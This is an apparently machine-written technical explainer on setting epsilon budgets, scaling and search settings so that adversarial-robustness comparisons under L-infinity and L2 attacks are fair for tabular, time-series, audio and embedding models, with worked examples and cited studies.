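# Choosing attack settings for fair robustness comparisons across L-infinity and L2 attacks on non-image models

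## Background: gradient attacks and what makes a comparison fair

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually only slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. Most of the research concerns models that label photographs, but the definition also covers other kinds of input. A gradient attack finds adversarial examples automatically. It uses the model's gradient, a list of numbers that show how fast the model's error would change as each input feature changes, to decide which features to change and in which direction.

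In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) trained models on a table of nearly 400,000 loans from the peer-to-peer lender Lending Club to predict whether each borrower would repay. Their attacks could change only what an applicant might plausibly manipulate: annual income, debt-to-income ratio, revolving balance, the share of available credit in use, the stated purpose of the loan and the zip code. They rescaled the numerical columns to run from 0 to 1, and two of the attacks could move a feature by at most 0.1 on that scale. The simplest attack reduced the number of applicants whom a logistic regression model marked as likely defaulters from about 17,230 to about 15,950.

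The perturbation δ is the vector of changes added to the row. Its L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single feature, max |δᵢ|, and its L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, √(Σ δᵢ²). Suppose one applicant shifts the four numerical features by 0.10, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02, which gives an L-infinity norm of 0.10 and an L2 norm of about 0.151. A second applicant only overstates income, by 0.15, which gives 0.15 in both norms. The second applicant's change is 50% larger than the first's by L-infinity but slightly smaller by L2, so whether a change counts as small depends on the norm. An L-infinity limit lets an applicant misstate every answer a little, while an L2 limit allows one larger misstatement if the other answers stay close to the truth. Epsilon (ε) is the largest perturbation size allowed, in a stated norm and stated feature units.

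### The attacks and their scores

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of more than 100 attack implementations, divides attacks into two families. A fixed-budget attack looks for the perturbation within a given ε that makes the model's loss (its numerical measure of error) as large as possible. A minimum-norm attack has no ε and looks for the smallest δ that makes the model wrong.

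The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) is a fixed-budget attack that takes a single step, moving every feature by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The Basic Iterative Method (BIM) takes many smaller steps of this kind, and Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) is essentially BIM from a random starting point. The Carlini-Wagner attack is a minimum-norm attack, usually in L2, that minimizes the size of the perturbation plus a penalty that applies while the model still classifies the input correctly. DeepFool is another minimum-norm attack. It treats the model as linear near the input, steps to where the decision boundary would then lie, and repeats. AutoAttack is an ensemble of four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a minimum-norm attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

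Two scores summarise the results. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that end up misclassified, but papers differ over whether to count inputs that the model already had wrong. If a model classifies 826 of 1,000 applicants correctly and an attack flips 200 of those, robust accuracy is 62.6%. The success rate is 37.4% if the original mistakes are counted and 24.2% if they are excluded. Both success rates are correct, but a reader who sees only one can't tell which definition was used.

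A robustness curve plots robust accuracy against ε. A fixed-budget attack yields one point on the curve per run, while a minimum-norm attack yields the whole curve from one run, because robust accuracy at each ε is the fraction of examples whose adversarial distance exceeds ε.

### An attack gives only an upper bound

At any ε, true robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Usually nobody can compute it, because that would mean ruling out errors at every point in the allowed region, and an attack checks only a few of them. Any error an attack finds is real, but if it misses one, the input is wrongly counted as robust. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value for the tested inputs. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) notes that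 this bound might be arbitrarily loose. Similarly, each distance that a minimum-norm attack returns is an upper bound on the true minimum.

This reasoning uses no fact about pixels, so it carries over to tables, audio and sensor readings. It does assume that every perturbation the evaluator counts is a legal one. An attack that turns an applicant into 0.6 of a homeowner and 0.4 of a renter has found an error on a row that nobody could submit, and counting it can push the score below the true value. (Niewzwaag and colleagues avoid this by zeroing the gradient of the features their attacks may not touch.)

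The bound from a short attack can be loose enough to overstate two models' robustness and rank them in the wrong order. Mosbach and colleagues tested logit squeezing, a training method that discourages large logits, the raw class scores that a model turns into probabilities. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a ten-step PGD attack left the squeezed model with 27.0% robust accuracy and a model trained on adversarial examples (adversarial training) with 16.0%. When they ran 400 steps, each twice as large, from 100 random starting points, the squeezed model dropped to 1.7% and the adversarially trained one to 6.7%.

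*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) reported that a related method raised accuracy under PGD from 1.5% to 27.9% on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. According to Mosbach and colleagues, another team soon cut the accuracy of a model of this kind to 0.6%.

Those are old results on images, and evaluators now have better tools, but some still use weak attacks. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) uses single-step FGSM as its primary gradient-based robustness test, while acknowledging that robustness to FGSM is not a complete measure of robustness.

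### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Comparing the strength of several attacks on a model requires using the same trained model, test inputs, norm, range of ε and amount of computation for each attack. If the computation differs, an attack may come out strongest only because it uses more. Cinà and colleagues control for this by capping the number of forward and backward passes through the model. *TabAttackBench* (2025) also compares attacks with each other, measuring how effective and how imperceptible they are on tabular data.

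Comparing the robustness of several models to one threat is different, because the attacks serve only to measure the models. Robustness then depends on the worst that any attack can do to each input. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), the source of much of the standard advice on these evaluations, recommends taking the worst case for each input before averaging. Suppose one attack succeeds on applicants 1 to 40 out of 100 and another succeeds on applicants 21 to 60. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%, but together they succeed on 60 applicants, so robust accuracy is at most 40%.

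A single ε may also not be enough to rank models. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, recomputed AutoAttack's ranking of 20 CIFAR-10 models at a range of L2 budgets, and 17 of the models moved by at least five places. They recommend comparing whole robustness curves.

One model's scores under two norms are not directly comparable, even at the same ε, because they measure robustness to different sets of perturbations. No feature can change by more than the L2 length of the perturbation, so every perturbation within an L2 limit of 0.1 is also within an L-infinity limit of 0.1. Any model's true robust accuracy at that ε therefore cannot be lower under L2 than under L-infinity. A good result in one norm also does not predict a good result in the other. The CIFAR-10 model that Scionis and colleagues rank first under L-infinity ranks 16th of 20 under L2.

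*A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* (Carlini, 2019) found that DEEPSEC, a 2019 platform for testing attacks and defences, gave each defence a summary score averaged over attacks in three different norms. A score of 60% therefore meant that an attacker who picked a norm at random, then an attack at random, would fail 60% of the time, but no real attacker would choose this way. DEEPSEC's comparison of attacks was also flawed. Against one defence, a simple attack appeared to succeed 39% of the time and its stronger, iterative version only 16.3%, but the first rate was measured on 134 inputs that had already fooled an undefended model and the second on all 1,000.

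### Which settings to hold fixed

An attack has two groups of settings. Threat-model settings define which perturbations are allowed and what counts as success. They include the norm, ε, the feature scaling, the allowed ranges, which features may change, and the attacker's goal. For example, a lender may care only about bad loans that the model classifies as good. Search settings determine how thoroughly and effectively the attack looks for a successful perturbation within those limits. They include the step size, the number of iterations, restarts, the loss, and any search over constants.

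For comparing models, the rule is that threat-model settings must be identical across them, while search settings must be strong enough for each model and may differ. The first half is close to obvious, since two models that face different limits have sat different tests. The second half sounds less fair than it is. Call the share of inputs where an attack misses an error that exists its slack. Then for models A and B:

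measured A − measured B = (true A − true B) + (slack A − slack B)

Only the first bracket is of interest. Giving both models the same step size and iteration count does not ensure that their slacks are equal. In the CIFAR-10 case above, identical settings left a slack of at least 25.3 percentage points on the squeezed model and at least 9.3 on the adversarially trained one. A stronger search shrinks both slacks, which is the only dependable way to shrink the difference between them.

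Carlini and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the attacker's side. A threat model limits what an attacker may submit, but it should not limit how the attacker finds it. They doubt that many real adversaries could run 100 iterations but not 1,000. They also warn against default settings, which earlier researchers chose to suit earlier models. That warning probably matters more for non-image models. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022) assembled 576 attacks from the parts of known ones and ran them on seven datasets. They found that the best attack depended heavily on the domain, the threat model and whether the target had been adversarially trained.

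To check whether a search is strong enough, Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of iterations and seeing whether the attack succeeds more often. If it does, the search was too short. A lack of improvement is encouraging but doesn't prove the search was strong enough, because gradient masking, where a model's gradients carry little useful information, can stall an attack however many iterations it runs. Even without gradient masking, fixed-step PGD can level off early at a poor solution, as Croce and Hein (2020) showed on image models in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*.

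The credit-scoring study by Niewzwaag and colleagues illustrates the difficulty. It used the same 40 PGD steps of 0.01 on all three model types. That is more than enough for logistic regression, because the model is linear, so the best attack direction never changes and one full FGSM step already does the maximum damage. As expected, FGSM and PGD left it with the same ROC AUC (a ranking score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) of 0.862. They also tied on the transformer, a far less linear model, at 0.868. The transformer may behave almost linearly in the few features that the attacks could change, or PGD may have got stuck. DeepFool lowered the score further, to 0.856, but it isn't limited by ε, so its result doesn't show which explanation is right.

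### The case for identical search settings

Some evaluators prefer, with good reason, to use the same search settings for every model. This is simple, and anyone can reproduce it. An evaluator who tunes the attack separately for each model can tune it more thoroughly against a rival's model than against their own, and readers can't tell from the published table.

Croce and Hein make this case best in the paper that introduced AutoAttack. They observed that even authors who tried to follow the 2019 advice could overestimate robustness, and they blamed the lack of a reliable procedure that works without retuning for each defence. They ran AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of attacks, on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It gave lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and lower by more than 10% for 13 models. According to *Reducing information dependency does not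 cause training data privacy* (2026), AutoAttack became a popular benchmark in response to the 2019 advice because of its fixed hyperparameters, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks.

This is strong evidence that a good frozen procedure beats careless tuning, but weaker evidence for frozen settings as such. AutoAttack's versions of PGD halve their step size when progress stalls, so two models tested with the same AutoAttack may be attacked with different step sizes. Croce and Hein themselves propose AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, and it does not always find the lowest robust accuracy. On 13 image models not used to build their ensembles, Scionis and colleagues always found L2 robust accuracy equal to or lower than AutoAttack's. At their largest budget, it was 1.5 points lower on average.

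Holding the search level fixed suits comparisons of attacks on one model, where fairness requires giving each attack the same amount of computation. Computation is also almost the only thing that can be equal, since PGD's step size has no counterpart in DeepFool. For comparing models, a frozen procedure is a sensible minimum, but a more direct remedy for hidden tuning is to run the same search over settings on every model, keep the worst result for each input, and publish the search. Tuning cannot create an adversarial example where none exists, so the way to cheat is to search too little, which readers can detect if the search is published.

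Using the same search settings for L-infinity and L2 attacks on one model makes little sense. A PGD step of 0.01 under L-infinity typically moves every feature by 0.01. For tabular data with 100 features, that is an L2 distance of 0.1. An L2 step of 0.01 covers a tenth of that distance.

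## What epsilon means when the inputs are not pixels

Every pixel in a photograph records brightness on the same scale, usually 0 to 255. An L-infinity ε of 8/255, the usual budget on CIFAR-10, therefore means that no pixel may change by more than eight brightness levels. The values in a table row have no common scale because, for example, income is in dollars and age is in years, so an ε of 0.1 has no meaning without a stated unit.

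### Scaling and unit conversion

Min-max scaling subtracts a feature's lowest training value and divides by its range, so that the column runs from 0 to 1. Standardisation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so that a value of 1 lies one standard deviation above average. To find the raw change that ε permits, multiply it by the same divisor:

- min-max scaling: largest raw change = ε × (maximum − minimum)
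- standardisation: largest raw change = ε × standard deviation

In an invented training set, incomes run from $10,000 to $210,000, with a mean of $60,000 and a standard deviation of $40,000. Ages run from 20 to 80, with a mean of 44 and a standard deviation of 15. One applicant is 35 and earns $50,000.

| Feature | Raw value | Min-max value | Change allowed at ε = 0.1 | Standardised value | Change allowed at ε = 0.1 |
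|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $50,000 | 0.20 | ±$20,000 | −0.25 | ±$4,000 |
| Age | 35 | 0.25 | ±6 years | −0.60 | ±1.5 years |

For the same ε, min-max scaling lets the applicant misstate income by five times as much as standardisation does, and age by four times as much. The ratio of range to standard deviation differs across features, so no single factor converts an ε for one scaling into an equivalent ε for the other.

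In L2, the scaling also determines how changes in different features weigh against each other. A one-year change in age uses as much of the budget as a $3,333 change in income under min-max scaling, and as much as a $2,667 change under standardisation. An evaluator who chooses a scaler for training also sets these equivalences, probably without meaning to.

Min-max budgets are also more sensitive than standardised ones to outliers, which can enlarge a budget even though the attacker hasn't changed. Adding one applicant who earns $2,010,000 increases the income range from $200,000 to $2 million. An ε of 0.1 then permits a change of $200,000, so the applicant earning $50,000 can claim $250,000, more than anyone in the original data earned. If the training set has 10,000 rows, the same outlier raises the standard deviation only to about $44,500 and the standardised budget from $4,000 to about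 $4,450.

It is safest to fix the budget in raw units and convert it for each model. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (Ma, 2026) did this for classifiers that predict the next day's gold price movement from charts, with the budget applied to raw pixel values between 0 and 1. For models that took standardised inputs, Ma divided both ε and the step size by the standard deviation and converted the limits of the valid range as well. All three conversions matter. For example, an evaluator who converts ε but not the step size also changes how the attack searches. A simpler way to get the same result is to make the scaler the first layer of the model and attack the raw input. Models with different scalers are then tested under the same threat model.

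### Per-feature budgets, valid ranges and categories

Each feature can have its own ε. An evaluator can allow income to change by up to $5,000 and revolving balance by up to $500, and write the rule as |δᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for each feature i. Dividing each change by its own budget, uᵢ = δᵢ/εᵢ, turns the rule into max |uᵢ| ≤ 1, which is an ordinary L-infinity attack with ε = 1 that any standard library can run. The same algebra shows that applying a single ε to scaled features also sets a budget for each feature, so an evaluator who doesn't choose these budgets deliberately gets the ones the scaler implies.

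A feature that the attacker cannot change gets a budget of zero. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a robustness benchmark for neural networks on tabular data, applies this rule to 19 features of the Lending Club data that the lender controls. In the benchmark's botnet-detection data, only 432 of 756 features can change.

In addition to staying within the budget, the attack must clip each value to a valid range. Otherwise, a budget of ±$20,000 would let someone who earns $12,000 report a negative income. For the loan data, Simonetto and colleagues take the range from the minimum and maximum in the training set. This is practical, but an outlier can widen the range just as it widens a min-max budget.

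A perturbed row can keep every feature within its allowed range and still be implausible. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang et al., 2024) reports examples from running DeepFool on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. The attack turned an 80-year-old with no prior offences into an 18-year-old with 38, but left the age category at "Greater than 45". It gave an 83-year-old the same new age and number of priors, which suggests that only the limits of the allowed ranges kept it from changing these features further.

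Categorical features cause a different problem. Models usually receive them in one-hot form, with one column per category and a 1 in the column that applies. Switching from renter (1, 0, 0) to owner (0, 1, 0) changes two columns by 1 each, which is a distance of 1 in L-infinity and √2 (about 1.41) in L2. With an L-infinity ε of 0.3, the furthest an attack can move toward owner is (0.7, 0.3, 0), which is not a valid category. Rounding to the largest entry restores the original category for any L-infinity ε below 0.5. An attack with an ε that small therefore never tests a change of category, only the model's response to invalid fractions or, after rounding, to the original category.

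An attack can appear to respect immutable features only because its perturbations are too small to change a one-hot category. On Adult, a census dataset, He and colleagues found that DeepFool changed a person's recorded race in 648 of 6,513 adversarial examples against a neural network, and marital status in 1,096. FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner changed neither, which He and colleagues attribute to the attacks' inability to change features encoded as one-hot columns. FGSM and PGD had an ε of 0.3, and Carlini-Wagner's perturbations on that model averaged only 0.16 in L-infinity.

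A larger ε is not a good remedy. An L2 budget of 5 on one-hot columns could allow 12 category switches in one row, since 12 switches have an L2 distance of √24, or about 4.9, and it would let the numerical features move almost anywhere. Standardising the one-hot columns adds another problem, because the size of a switch then depends on how common the category is. A category that applies to 1% of rows has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so switching into it changes that column by about 10, while switching into a common category changes its column by about 2. It is cleaner to give categories their own rule, such as a list of permitted switches or a maximum number of them, and to keep ε for the numerical features. Constraint-aware attacks, which a later section covers, can search under such rules.

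### Tables

Even with sensible budgets, one norm gives a thin description of a change to a row. He and colleagues propose four measures of how noticeable it is:

- Proximity is the ordinary L2 or L-infinity norm of δ.
- Sparsity is the number of features that changed.
- Deviation is the Mahalanobis distance, √(δV⁻¹δᵀ), where V is the covariance matrix of the data. It grows when a change runs against the usual correlations, for example when income rises but the features that normally rise with it stay put.
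- Sensitivity adds up |δᵢ| divided by the standard deviation of feature i, over the numerical features, so it penalises changes to features that normally vary little.

Unlike proximity, deviation and sensitivity keep the same values when someone rescales the features, because the scale of δ cancels against the scale of V or of the standard deviation. Two teams with different scalers can therefore compare these values directly.

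The measures can rank the same attacks differently, and an attack that scores well can still make implausible changes. On a diabetes dataset with eight features, FGSM at ε = 0.3 and Carlini-Wagner each succeeded on 75% of inputs to a logistic regression model. Carlini-Wagner had a mean L2 norm of 0.19, compared with 0.78 for FGSM, and about a quarter of FGSM's deviation, but it changed all eight features while FGSM changed 7.4 on average. In one patient's record, Carlini-Wagner raised the body mass index from 30.2 to 43.2 and the glucose reading from 86 to 136, which a doctor would probably notice. He et al. add three checks that require domain knowledge: whether fixed features stayed fixed, whether values are feasible, and whether related features are still consistent with each other.

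The budgets in use vary widely. Simonetto and colleagues use an L2 budget of 0.5 on min-max scaled features and also test 0.25, 1 and 5. *FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that assess financial risk, uses an L-infinity ε of 0.1 in standardised units, which would be only $4,000 of income in the invented loan data. It reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model finds rare cases such as fraud. Under attack, this score fell from 0.626 to 0.005 on one of the four datasets, but only from 0.683 to 0.598 on another.

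### Time series and sensor readings

A sensor reading has a physical unit, and the natural scale for epsilon is the sensor's own noise. Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026) used this scale in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, which tests a network at CERN, the particle-physics laboratory. The network reads two beam-loss monitors while a crystal rotates and reports when the crystal is aligned. Fink and colleagues measured the noise in normal signals and set two limits. A disturbance common to both channels, such as a beam fluctuation, could reach 0.10 standard deviations of the window, and independent noise in each channel could add up to 0.02 standard deviations.

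Accuracy fell from 93.9% on clean data to 87.2% at half the chosen budget, 79.4% at the chosen budget, and 39.2% at double that budget. A twofold error in the noise estimate would therefore change the conclusion about this network's robustness.

Many time-series pipelines, unlike most tabular ones, normalise each window by its own mean and standard deviation, so an attack on the input also changes the scaler. Every normalised window has a mean of exactly 0 and a standard deviation of exactly 1. Changing a single normalised value generally breaks this, so no real signal could have produced the result. Fink and colleagues prove that an L-infinity ball around a normalised window always contains such impossible inputs, however small ε is.

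In one of their tests, the attack could also alter the zeros that pad short windows to a fixed length. The attack software reported a robust accuracy of 71.6%, which rose to 91.9% when Fink and colleagues checked each result in the real pipeline and discarded the invalid ones. An attack that respected the padding and the normalisation from the start gave 83.8%. Counting impossible inputs therefore understated the network's robustness. Discarding them afterwards overstated it, because the attack had spent part of its search on invalid inputs, so avoiding both errors requires restricting the search to valid inputs from the start.

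In forecasting, *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) lets each value change by at most 10% of itself, so a value of zero cannot change at all. This limit suits quantities with a true zero, such as electricity demand. It works badly for temperature because it depends on the scale used. At 20°C the limit is 2 degrees, but the same temperature is 293 kelvin, and 10% of that is 29 degrees.

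Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, attacked large forecasting models trained on data from many fields. They multiply an ε between 0.25 and 1 by the variance of the input. Variance is in squared units, so the formula as written depends on the unit of measurement. For a series with a standard deviation of 2 megawatts, ε = 0.5 permits a change of 2 megawatts, or one standard deviation. If the same series is recorded in kilowatts, the same ε permits a change of 1,000 standard deviations. Multiplying by the standard deviation instead, as Fink and colleagues do, avoids this dependence on units.

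Readers need to know how each team scaled its time series before they can compare ε values or step sizes across papers. Among papers on time-series classification, *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* (2025) sets ε to 0.25 for every attack. *ReLATE+* (2025), a system for detecting attacks and choosing resilient models, tests values that include 0.01 and 0.2. *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (2025) uses a step of 0.1 for FGSM and steps of 0.0005 for PGD, and describes these settings as stealthy.

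Series length also matters, and it affects the two norms in opposite ways. A change of 0.1 at every step of a 128-step series has an L2 norm of 0.1 × √128, about 1.13. Spread evenly over 512 steps, the same L2 norm allows a change of only 0.05 per step. A fixed L2 ε therefore gets stricter per step as series get longer, so it should grow with the square root of the length to keep the typical change per step the same. A fixed L-infinity ε keeps the limit per step but gives the attacker more steps to change. When Zhang and colleagues let PGD change half of the time steps and lengthened the input from 128 to 512, forecasting error rose more than sevenfold. They also argue that a single norm is not enough for time series, and cap both the size of each change and the share of steps that may change.

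### Audio

In audio the natural unit is the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, which compares the recording x with the perturbation. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) gives the usual formula, and *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) turns it round to obtain a budget:

SNR = 20 log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂), so ε = ‖x‖₂ × 10^(−SNR/20)

*Hearing the Unspoken* uses a 20 dB budget, which allows a perturbation with up to a tenth of the recording's L2 norm. A 40 dB budget allows up to a hundredth, and a 0 dB budget allows a perturbation as strong as the speech. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) calibrates L2 PGD to five levels between 0 and 40 dB.

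A decibel budget adjusts for length because the norm of a steady recording also grows with the square root of its length. It doesn't control where the perturbation goes. With a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB over ten seconds of steady speech, an attack could put all of its energy into one second, where the ratio would be only 10 dB. *Hearing the Unspoken* calls its ε a root-mean-square (RMS) bound, but its formula gives an L2 norm, which is larger than the RMS amplitude by the square root of the number of samples. For ten seconds at 16,000 samples per second, that is a factor of 400.

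*TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) sets a minimum signal-to-noise ratio of 27 dB but enforces it in L-infinity, so no sample may change by more than about 4.5% of the recording's RMS amplitude. The limit is about 0.0022 for a recording with an RMS amplitude of 0.05, and lower for a quieter one. This is stricter than requiring 27 dB alone, which would allow larger changes to a few samples (the next section covers conversion between norms). Perturbations made on a public speech model still raised the average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6% in models fine-tuned from it.

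A fixed ε on the waveform is also common. In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) scaled each recording to a peak of 1 and tested five values of ε on models including OpenAI's Whisper. They measured sound quality with PESQ, which automatically compares a recording with the clean original. Unaltered speech scored 4.64.

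| ε | PESQ under PGD | Word error rate under PGD | Word error rate under random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 4.64 | 5.25% | n/a |
| 0.0001 | 4.63 | 6.75% | 5.28% |
| 0.001 | 4.12 | 38.46% | 5.21% |
| 0.005 | 2.85 | 76.78% | 5.51% |
| 0.01 | 2.16 | 82.09% | 5.60% |
| 0.02 | 1.59 | 95.52% | 6.14% |

The image default of 8/255 does not carry over. It is about 0.031, larger than any budget here, and quality has already collapsed at 0.02. The noise column is a check that takes little compute and works for any kind of data. If random noise within the budget already breaks a model, ε is too large to reveal much about adversarial perturbations in particular.

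Quality scores alone don't determine ε, however. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) considered budgets from 0.001 to 0.02 and chose 0.02 because it gave the most damaging attack that kept three predicted quality scores above 2.5. Prescott and colleagues measured a PESQ of about 1.6 at the same ε. Both results may be right, since the recordings differ and the three predictors, unlike PESQ, rate a recording without comparing it with the original. But whether 0.02 is acceptable evidently depends on the quality measure.

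### Other signals, agents and embeddings

The decibel formula also works for radio, where the perturbation can also be compared with the receiver's own noise, since a perturbation weaker than that noise would be hard to notice. Biomedical signals have physical units, such as millivolts for an electrocardiogram, and a budget in millivolts means the same thing however the model normalises its inputs.

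A reinforcement-learning agent often observes joint angles, speeds and forces. Many agents divide each of these by a running standard deviation computed during training. If a slow-moving agent's joint speeds had a standard deviation of 0.5 radians per second and a fast-moving agent's had 2, then ε = 0.1 would permit sensor errors of 0.05 radians per second for the first and 0.2 for the second. The fast-moving agent would face errors four times as large and might look less robust for that reason alone. A fair comparison therefore needs ε to be set in the sensors' raw units.

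Text classifiers turn each word or word fragment into a vector called an embedding, and attacks can perturb that vector. Its coordinates have no unit. If you multiply every embedding by 10 and divide the next layer's weights by 10, the model gives exactly the same answers, but a fixed ε is now ten times smaller relative to the embeddings. A budget proportional to the embedding's norm, such as 5% of ‖e‖₂, removes this dependence on scale as long as the rescaling is uniform. It also helps to measure the distance to the nearest other word's embedding. If ε is smaller than that distance, the attack can't reach another word, so it tests how smoothly the model behaves around a word rather than whether rewording would fool it.

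The budgets described so far, with the quantity that each ε multiplies, are as follows.

| Data | Study | Norm and ε | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan table | Niewzwaag and colleagues | L-infinity, 0.1 | Feature's range |
| Fraud and credit tables | *FraudBench* | L-infinity, 0.1 | Feature's standard deviation |
| Five mixed tables | Simonetto and colleagues | L2, 0.5 (also 0.25, 1 and 5) | Feature ranges |
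| Beam-loss sensors | Fink and colleagues | L-infinity, 0.10 shared plus 0.02 independent | Window's standard deviation, per channel |
| Forecasting | *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* | L-infinity, 0.1 | Each original value |
| Forecasting | Zhang and colleagues | L-infinity, 0.25 to 1 | Variance of the input |
| Speech | Prescott and colleagues | L-infinity, 0.0001 to 0.02 | Peak amplitude |
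| Speech | Nafez and colleagues | L-infinity, about 0.045 (27 dB) | RMS amplitude |
| Speech | *Hearing the Unspoken* | L2, 0.1 (20 dB) | Recording's L2 norm |

### Ways to justify an epsilon

Measurement noise is the most objective basis for ε when the inputs come from sensors, because anyone can record a quiet signal and check. The evaluator still has to choose how many standard deviations of noise to allow. If the noise is roughly Gaussian, three standard deviations cover 99.7% of readings, but one or two readings in a window of 630 would normally fall outside, so an L-infinity budget meant to cover the whole window needs to be nearer four. A noise-based ε keeps disturbances to a realistic size, but an attack can arrange them in a pattern that random noise would almost never produce. In the tests by Prescott and colleagues, random noise at ε = 0.001 left Whisper's word error rate unchanged,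 while PGD raised it to 38%.

Defining ε by attacker cost suits fraud, credit and other settings where someone gains by lying. *FraudBench* describes its own ε as a stress test, not a full model of an attacker's costs, and calls for budgets in money. If changing feature i by one unit costs cᵢ dollars, a budget of B dollars limits the attacker to Σ cᵢ|δᵢ| ≤ B, which is a weighted L1 ball rather than an L-infinity or L2 ball. An L-infinity limit gives the attacker a separate budget for each feature. L2 makes each extra dollar of misstatement cost more than the last, which may be realistic if big lies attract more scrutiny. Monetary budgets are hard to set because the costs are usually guesses.

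The distance between classes limits how large ε can usefully be. Suppose two correctly labelled inputs belong to different classes and lie less than 2ε apart. The point halfway between them is within ε of both, and no model can give it both labels, so no model can be robust on both inputs. An evaluator can find the closest pairs from different classes before running any attack. In a loan table, though, near-identical applicants often have different outcomes, so the smallest distance may be close to zero, and a low percentile of the distances is more useful.

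Human detection is the usual basis for choosing ε for images, and it carries over to audio with the reservations above. For plotted time series, the evidence is thin. Wessell (2023), in *The Evaluation of Distance Metrics for Generating Adversarial Perturbations*, observed that researchers often apply L2 and L-infinity to time series by default, and ran a reader study to find which distances best match human perception. For tables, Simonetto and colleagues say that nobody has tested the proposed measures of imperceptibility against human judgment. Often no human looks at the row, so it matters more whether an automatic check would catch the change. *ReLATE+* found that its detectors did much worse at ε = 0.01 than at larger values, and that one type of detector was almost always right under several attacks at ε = 0.2. An organisation with its own monitor could set ε at the largest size that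 the monitor tends to miss.

### Whether a norm ball is the right model at all

Many researchers object that outside images, an epsilon ball includes changes that could not really occur. A fraudster can raise a stated income but cannot alter the bank's own records, and features computed from other features must stay consistent with them. There is good evidence for this objection. For models with standard training, Simonetto and colleagues found no relationship between robustness to attacks that ignored such rules and robustness to attacks that obeyed them. They warn that ignoring the rules overestimates robustness and leads to a poor choice of model. This fits the CERN result above, since the Simonetto benchmark also treats invalid examples as failed attacks.

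Researchers who use norm balls mostly don't claim that the perturbations are realistic. Ma calls the pixel budget on gold charts a stress test of the model's sensitivity, not a picture of what a market manipulator could do. As a stress test, a norm ball is exact and reproducible, and if it contains every realistic change, a model that is truly robust inside it is also robust to those changes. But a model that fails somewhere in the ball may fail only on rows that could never occur, so a ranking based on such failures may be a poor guide to robustness in deployment.

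The objection seems right about a ball with no other constraints, measured in whatever units the scaler produced, but much weaker against balls in general. Simonetto and colleagues keep an L2 limit and add the rules of the domain as constraints. Fink and colleagues go further and choose new coordinates, one set for the disturbance common to both channels and one for each channel's own noise. Their attack is still ordinary L-infinity PGD with ε = 1, but every point it can reach is a signal that the monitors could plausibly record.

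## Matching L-infinity and L2 budgets and choosing the epsilon grid

If an evaluator attacks 30 scaled features with a limit of 0.1 under both L-infinity and L2, the L2 attack is far weaker, because the L2 limit covers the whole perturbation, while the L-infinity limit applies to each feature separately.

### How far apart the two norms can be

Let d be the number of features that the attacker can change. The squared L2 norm is the sum of d squared changes. That sum is at least as large as its largest term, ‖δ‖∞², and at most d times as large. Taking square roots gives:

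‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d × ‖δ‖∞

The two norms are equal when only one feature changes. For a given L-infinity norm, the L2 norm is largest when every feature changes by the same amount. With 30 features, a perturbation with an L-infinity norm of 0.1 can have any L2 norm from 0.1 to 0.548.

The L-infinity limit defines a box around the original row. The L2 ball of radius 0.1 fits inside this box and touches it only at the centres of its faces. In 30 dimensions, the ball fills about one part in 50 trillion of the box's volume.

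Features that the attacker cannot change don't count toward d. In the botnet data that Simonetto and colleagues use, the attacker can change 432 of the 756 features, so √d is 20.8, not 27.5. For a time series, d is the number of channels times the number of time steps.

In *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019), Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer turn these inequalities into limits on robust accuracy:

L2 accuracy at √d × ε ≤ L-infinity accuracy at ε ≤ L2 accuracy at ε

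This holds for true robust accuracy, so if measured values violate it, one of the attacks has missed adversarial examples. Recording both norms of every adversarial example, whichever attack found it, is an easy safeguard. For example, an L2 attack that succeeds with a perturbation of L2 norm 0.09 also counts against the model at an L-infinity ε of 0.1, even if the L-infinity attack failed on that row.

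### The exact answer for a linear model

A linear model computes a score w·x + b and predicts one of two classes from its sign. The margin m is the score's distance from zero. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, the sum of wᵢδᵢ over the features, and the attacker wants this change to cancel the margin.

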